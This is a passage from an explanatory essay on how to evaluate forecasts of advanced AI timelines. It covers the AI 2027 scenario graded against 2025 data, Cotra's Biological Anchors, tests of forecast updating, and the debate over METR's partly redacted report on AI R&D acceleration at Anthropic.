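A single arrival date would settle all the questions even if we asked A and B about ten deadlines instead of one. If AI reaches the milestone in June 2029, the answer is no for every earlier deadline and yes for every later one. A person whose dates were too late will look wrong on several questions because of one mistake about one event, so we can't check calibration this way.

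People also disagree about what they are forecasting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several things a "timeline" can refer to, from the first AI with a certain ability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Suppose B's 40% was for a looser version of the milestone, and B would have given only 15% to A's stricter version. If AI then meets the stricter version, B's forecast for it beats A's by only log₂(0.15/0.10), or 0.58 bits, and the rest of the 2-bit lead came from a difference in wording.

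Some definitions may never produce an agreed date. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts advanced AI, uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches it when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. No company will face exactly that choice, so people will have to guess what a company would choose. The group's latest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If AI companies do slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive, the forecasters can fairly say the forecast no longer applies, and people will then argue about how much of a slowdown counts.

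### *AI 2027* against its own calendar

The final date gives only one outcome, so people have graded the claims that lead up to it. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch post by a volunteer on the project, AI agents in the scenario improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research. AI then passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

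In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, compared its numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They converted each comparison into a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. Some of the predictions were far off and others were close:

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
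| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18bn | About $20bn |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500bn in June 2025 | $500bn by October 2025 |

Combining the results by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

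The grade depends on choices like these, and on exactly what the scenario had predicted. One of its most important numbers was the "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Progress on this was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on a graph they had published, which contained an error. Reality was behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up research, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of that speedup for early 2025. They could hardly grade the size of the largest training runs, because AI companies don't publish it.

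We can use the pace to work out new dates. *AI 2027* put the leap from automated coding to superintelligence between the start and the end of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those become 32 and 51 months, so the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true dates would be later than this simple division gives, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. With that adjustment, their 65% figure gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

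A pace of 65% isn't a score, though, because the scenario came without probabilities. It described one course of events in detail, set in the year its writers considered most likely, and the most likely year can be well before the median. Here is an invented forecast that shows how:

| 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 41% |

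The forecast gives 2027 an 18% chance, the highest of any year before 2030, and if the remaining 41% is spread thinly over several decades, 2027 is the most likely year overall. Yet the median is in 2029, and the event has a 67% chance of not happening by the end of 2027. A person with this forecast could honestly write a scenario called *AI 2027* and expect that date to be too early.

The launch post's subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo later wrote that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 even when it published the scenario. So if 2027 ends without superintelligence, that will count against him only as much as his probabilities implied. But the scenario's title was a year, and many readers must have taken it for the forecast.

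### Cotra's Biological Anchors

A forecast can also be right about most of its steps and still give the wrong date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, published a long report that estimated when AI would match human abilities from the amount of computation needed to train it. She made five guesses at that amount, some of them based on the human brain, and took a weighted average. In its simplest form, the rest is division:

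$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{computation needed} / \text{computation available now})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}.$$

"Computation" here means effective computation, which grows when companies buy more chips and when researchers find ways to train the same AI with less computing. Her median was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes through the inputs to Cotra's model, using a report card that John Crox had made for a later version. Cotra was close on how fast companies' spending would grow and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She didn't account for companies training their models for longer. Her big error was to assume that algorithmic progress would raise efficiency by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure for 2020 to 2025 is about 200%.

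The assumed rate of efficiency growth matters a great deal. If AI needs a million times more effective computation, and physical computation grows 3.6 times a year as Epoch AI estimates, getting there would take nine years with efficiency growth of 30% a year and less than six with 200%. The gap is wider for some of Cotra's anchors, which require larger increases in computation.

Most of the gap between Cotra's number and 200% came from her evidence rather than her judgement. Her main source had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months, which is efficiency growth of 68% a year. Cotra suspected that this rate was too optimistic, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark and nobody could yet aim at an AI that would transform the world, so she chose a slower one. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment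 accounts for about 30% of the gap, and the other 70% was already in the evidence she had. Even the fastest rate she mentioned, a halving every 13 months, is only 90% a year.

Later research showed that measured progress varies about tenfold depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks such as matching AlexNet. Cotra couldn't have read that in 2020, but she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model and expected many readers to want to change her number. That leaves her open to criticism for how she gathered evidence, though she knew of only one other systematic study, so more reading might not have changed much.

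Cotra's original date has not arrived, so it cannot yet be proved wrong. Astral Codex Ten calls it about twenty years too late, but this judgment compares it with other forecasts, since most people in the debate now expect such AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra herself had moved the date to 2040 by 2022. The audit of her inputs is better evidence, because people have measured spending, prices and efficiency. Judgments of her five guesses at the computation needed still rest mostly on impression.

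### What changes of mind can show

We can also examine how forecasters revise their dates. By the tower property, an ideal forecaster can't expect their probability to be higher or lower next month on average. But a forecast can keep drifting in one direction without being a bad one, though critics sometimes conclude otherwise.

If an event has a 20% chance of happening within a year, with the same risk every month, the probability that it happens by the original deadline should fall to 18.5% after a month without it. At the start, there was about a 98% chance of this small fall and a 2% chance of a jump to 100%, so the expected change was zero. Anyone who bets that next month's forecast will be lower will nearly always win, although the forecaster has done nothing wrong. Similarly, in the invented forecast above, a year without the event moves the median date about three months later.

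Economists have a better test than direction. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, add up the squares of all the changes in a forecast. For an ideal forecaster who starts at $p_0$ and continues until the outcome is known,

$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0).$$

If a forecast starts at 20%, its squared changes should add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average, because an ideal forecaster's changes are uncorrelated with one another and so their variances add up to the variance of the final value, which is 0 or 1. In the test-result example, the test result contributes 0.0675 on average and the outcome contributes the remaining 0.0925.

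If a forecast goes from 20% to 40% and back, twice, the squared changes already add up to 0.16, the expected total for a forecast that starts at 20%, yet the forecaster is no more certain than at the start. Somebody who does this on question after question is overreacting to news. An average total well below the expected one suggests the opposite fault, becoming confident with too little movement. A single question is weak evidence of either fault, because the total varies a lot even for an ideal forecaster. For example, a forecast that stays at 20% and then jumps to the answer has a total of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't.

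The AI Futures Project has changed its mind in public several times:

| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Scenario set in 2027, median later |
| Around the end of 2025 | Not specified | Kokotajlo: around 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
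| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

The rows concern different milestones (an Automated Coder need only replace a company's software engineers), and most of them are medians or likely years, so they don't show that the group went from 2027 to 2030 and back. The Augenblick–Rabin test needs the probability of one fixed event at each date, and medians can't replace it. If someone puts 45% on the next two years and the rest after 2040, moving just over five percentage points to the earlier period brings their median forward by more than a decade.

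An example with invented probabilities shows what the test would involve. Suppose a member of the group gave the researcher milestone a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, then changed the forecast to 20%, 25%, 27% and finally 60%. The squared changes total 0.134, of which the last contributes 0.109. At 60%, an ideal forecaster should expect another 0.24 before the answer is known. That brings the total to 0.374, well above the average of 0.2275 for an ideal forecaster who starts at 35%. But someone who stayed at 35% until the event happened would have a total of 0.42, so this record isn't enough to show that the forecaster updated badly.

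The reasons for a revision are more informative than its size. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave four in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They had switched to an improved version of the time-horizon measurements, added three new models, and shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. The first three reasons are mostly responses to data, but the fourth is a judgement. At one doubling every four months, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

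By August they had changed the method too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any does. The method they now prefer starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, then extend the trend. A change of method can move a forecast without any new evidence, so a critic should separate those shifts from the ones that new evidence caused. In this case the dates got only slightly earlier.

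The November revision was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that had now appeared. A forecaster who sees something they thought so unlikely ought to revise their forecast a lot. The acceleration is also some evidence that 4% was too low, just as an event that happens is evidence against a forecast that gave it 8%.

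### The METR report

The biggest reason for the November revision was a report based on evidence that almost nobody can see. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its staff looked at internal test scores, data on computing and headcount, and records of how employees use AI, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

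It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI's help with the research. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74) and calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, two of them had graded the same quantity as behind the scenario, so the pace measured over one year can be a poor guide to the next.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. Much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

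The main remaining public evidence is a company-level version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been misleadingly low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

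Outsiders can still learn from a conclusion without seeing the evidence. A reader might think it 20% likely that Anthropic's progress had really doubled, and expect METR to report a doubling 70% of the time if it was true and 15% of the time if it wasn't. After METR reports a doubling, that reader should raise their estimate to 54%. A more suspicious reader, who otherwise agrees but thinks METR would have reported a doubling 40% of the time even if it was false, should go up only to 30%. Neither can tell from the report which of them is right about METR.

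The redactions also make it hard to avoid counting the same evidence twice. METR's staff saw figures on how much code Anthropic's employees produce, and Anthropic had already published some of these figures itself. In July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, cited the published figure that contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, he inferred that AI coding tools had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed. A reader who had accepted his argument in July should have changed their forecast less in November than one who hadn't, but can't tell how much less without knowing how much METR relied on the same numbers.

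### Should outsiders have moved earlier?

Mowshowitz thinks most of the people who revised their forecasts in November were correcting an old mistake. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), he calls the result "not a surprise". People inside the companies had been saying loudly for months that their private information pointed to fast progress. He asks what else anyone had expected to read in a report from inside Anthropic.

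The tower property makes this charge precise. Suppose that a report of a doubling would move someone to 50% on very capable AI by a certain date, and any other report would leave them at 10%. If they thought a report of a doubling was 80% likely, they should already have been at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they were at 20%, they can defend that forecast only by saying that they had given such a report a 25% chance.

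Public evidence supports Mowshowitz. Six weeks before METR published, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for one model, and a later estimate from public information was about 1.7. Adding the scores of the unreleased models raised this only to about 1.9, so the private data added little on the one measure that outsiders can compare. The unreleased models did change the shape of the trend. With public models alone, someone could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration.

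But well-informed people were surprised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had also publicly suggested a lower figure, writing in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and the company considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

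An outsider who took the public sentence at face value could reasonably have estimated a lower speed-up, but not one near 1, because "not yet by a factor of 2" is an odd way to describe a speed-up of 1.2. Mowshowitz's charge is fair against anyone who had given hardly any probability to a large acceleration, but much weaker against someone who had given it 25%. We would also need the probabilities he held in the summer to score his claim that he had already made his major updates. He now gives the researcher milestone in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the probability given by the forecasters he criticises for moving late.

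### Evidence in the other direction

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the alarmed forecasters have been looking at the wrong data. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own employees use AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and the figures in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times as long.

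Everyone had expected some gap, because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. That leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. If time horizons double about every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April, a constant gap of that size delays the milestones by only six to eight months. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for a constant gap. His stronger claim is that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. His evidence is that OpenAI's rose much less between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends implied. This is only four months of data from one company, but a slower trend would delay the milestones by years.

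Naam also disputes the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He argues that much of it was the company catching up with its rivals, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a lot of the rest. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Both the economists and METR could be right, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs. Evidence from OpenAI supports Naam. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's researchers found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Mother Jones also judged OpenAI's published data to be richer than METR's report.

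The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, not by doing research alone. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute tasks a day could well work twice as fast, even if AI would fail at anything that takes a week. The disagreement is about future progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to do the whole job, so the length of messy task that AI can finish matters more for that milestone than how much AI helps a person. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

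Anyone can examine Naam's data, so a reader who can't see the redacted evidence can reasonably give them more weight than METR's staff would. Someone who has seen both might correctly reach earlier dates than that reader.

### Insiders with something at stake

Anthropic had reasons to exaggerate its progress and reasons to play it down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was preparing for what could be the largest public share offering in history. Investors like to hear about fast progress, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a threshold. METR found that the public risk report understated the acceleration, which fits the second motive better. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed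 little catastrophic risk, but they thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

The redactions also have two possible explanations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the hidden details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His explanation is plausible, but a company with something to hide would give the same one. Anthropic chose which evidence the public would see, but the damage is limited because METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, including any that were unwelcome to Anthropic.

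METR takes no money from AI companies, apart from free use of their models. But it depends on them for access, some of its staff have close friends there, and one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic publicly is some reassurance. In May 2026 it published a review finding that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026).

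Employees' own estimates deserve the least trust, even when the employees are sincere. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times their normal productivity, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR estimates that the company's progress as a whole has sped up by a factor of 2. Part of the gap exists because a person can produce 12 times as much without the research going 12 times as fast, but people are also bad at estimating their own productivity. When an earlier survey of heavy users found a median speed-up of 2, a commenter in a discussion started by wunan dismissed it, saying METR had once measured such claims and found them too high. The polls could still be useful for tracking change, because if employees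 always exaggerate by the same factor, a doubling in their answers reflects a real doubling. But nobody knows whether the factor stays the same.

Outsiders can guard against motivated reasoning, including their own, by saying in advance which private facts would change their forecast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this in April 2026. Its author said he would radically shorten his timelines if a fourfold gain turned out to be real, and guessed that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it didn't. He asked for a survey of employees who understood exactly what the different measures of uplift meant. By November, staff were reporting a gain three times as large as the one in his title, but in informal Slack polls rather than the survey he had asked for.
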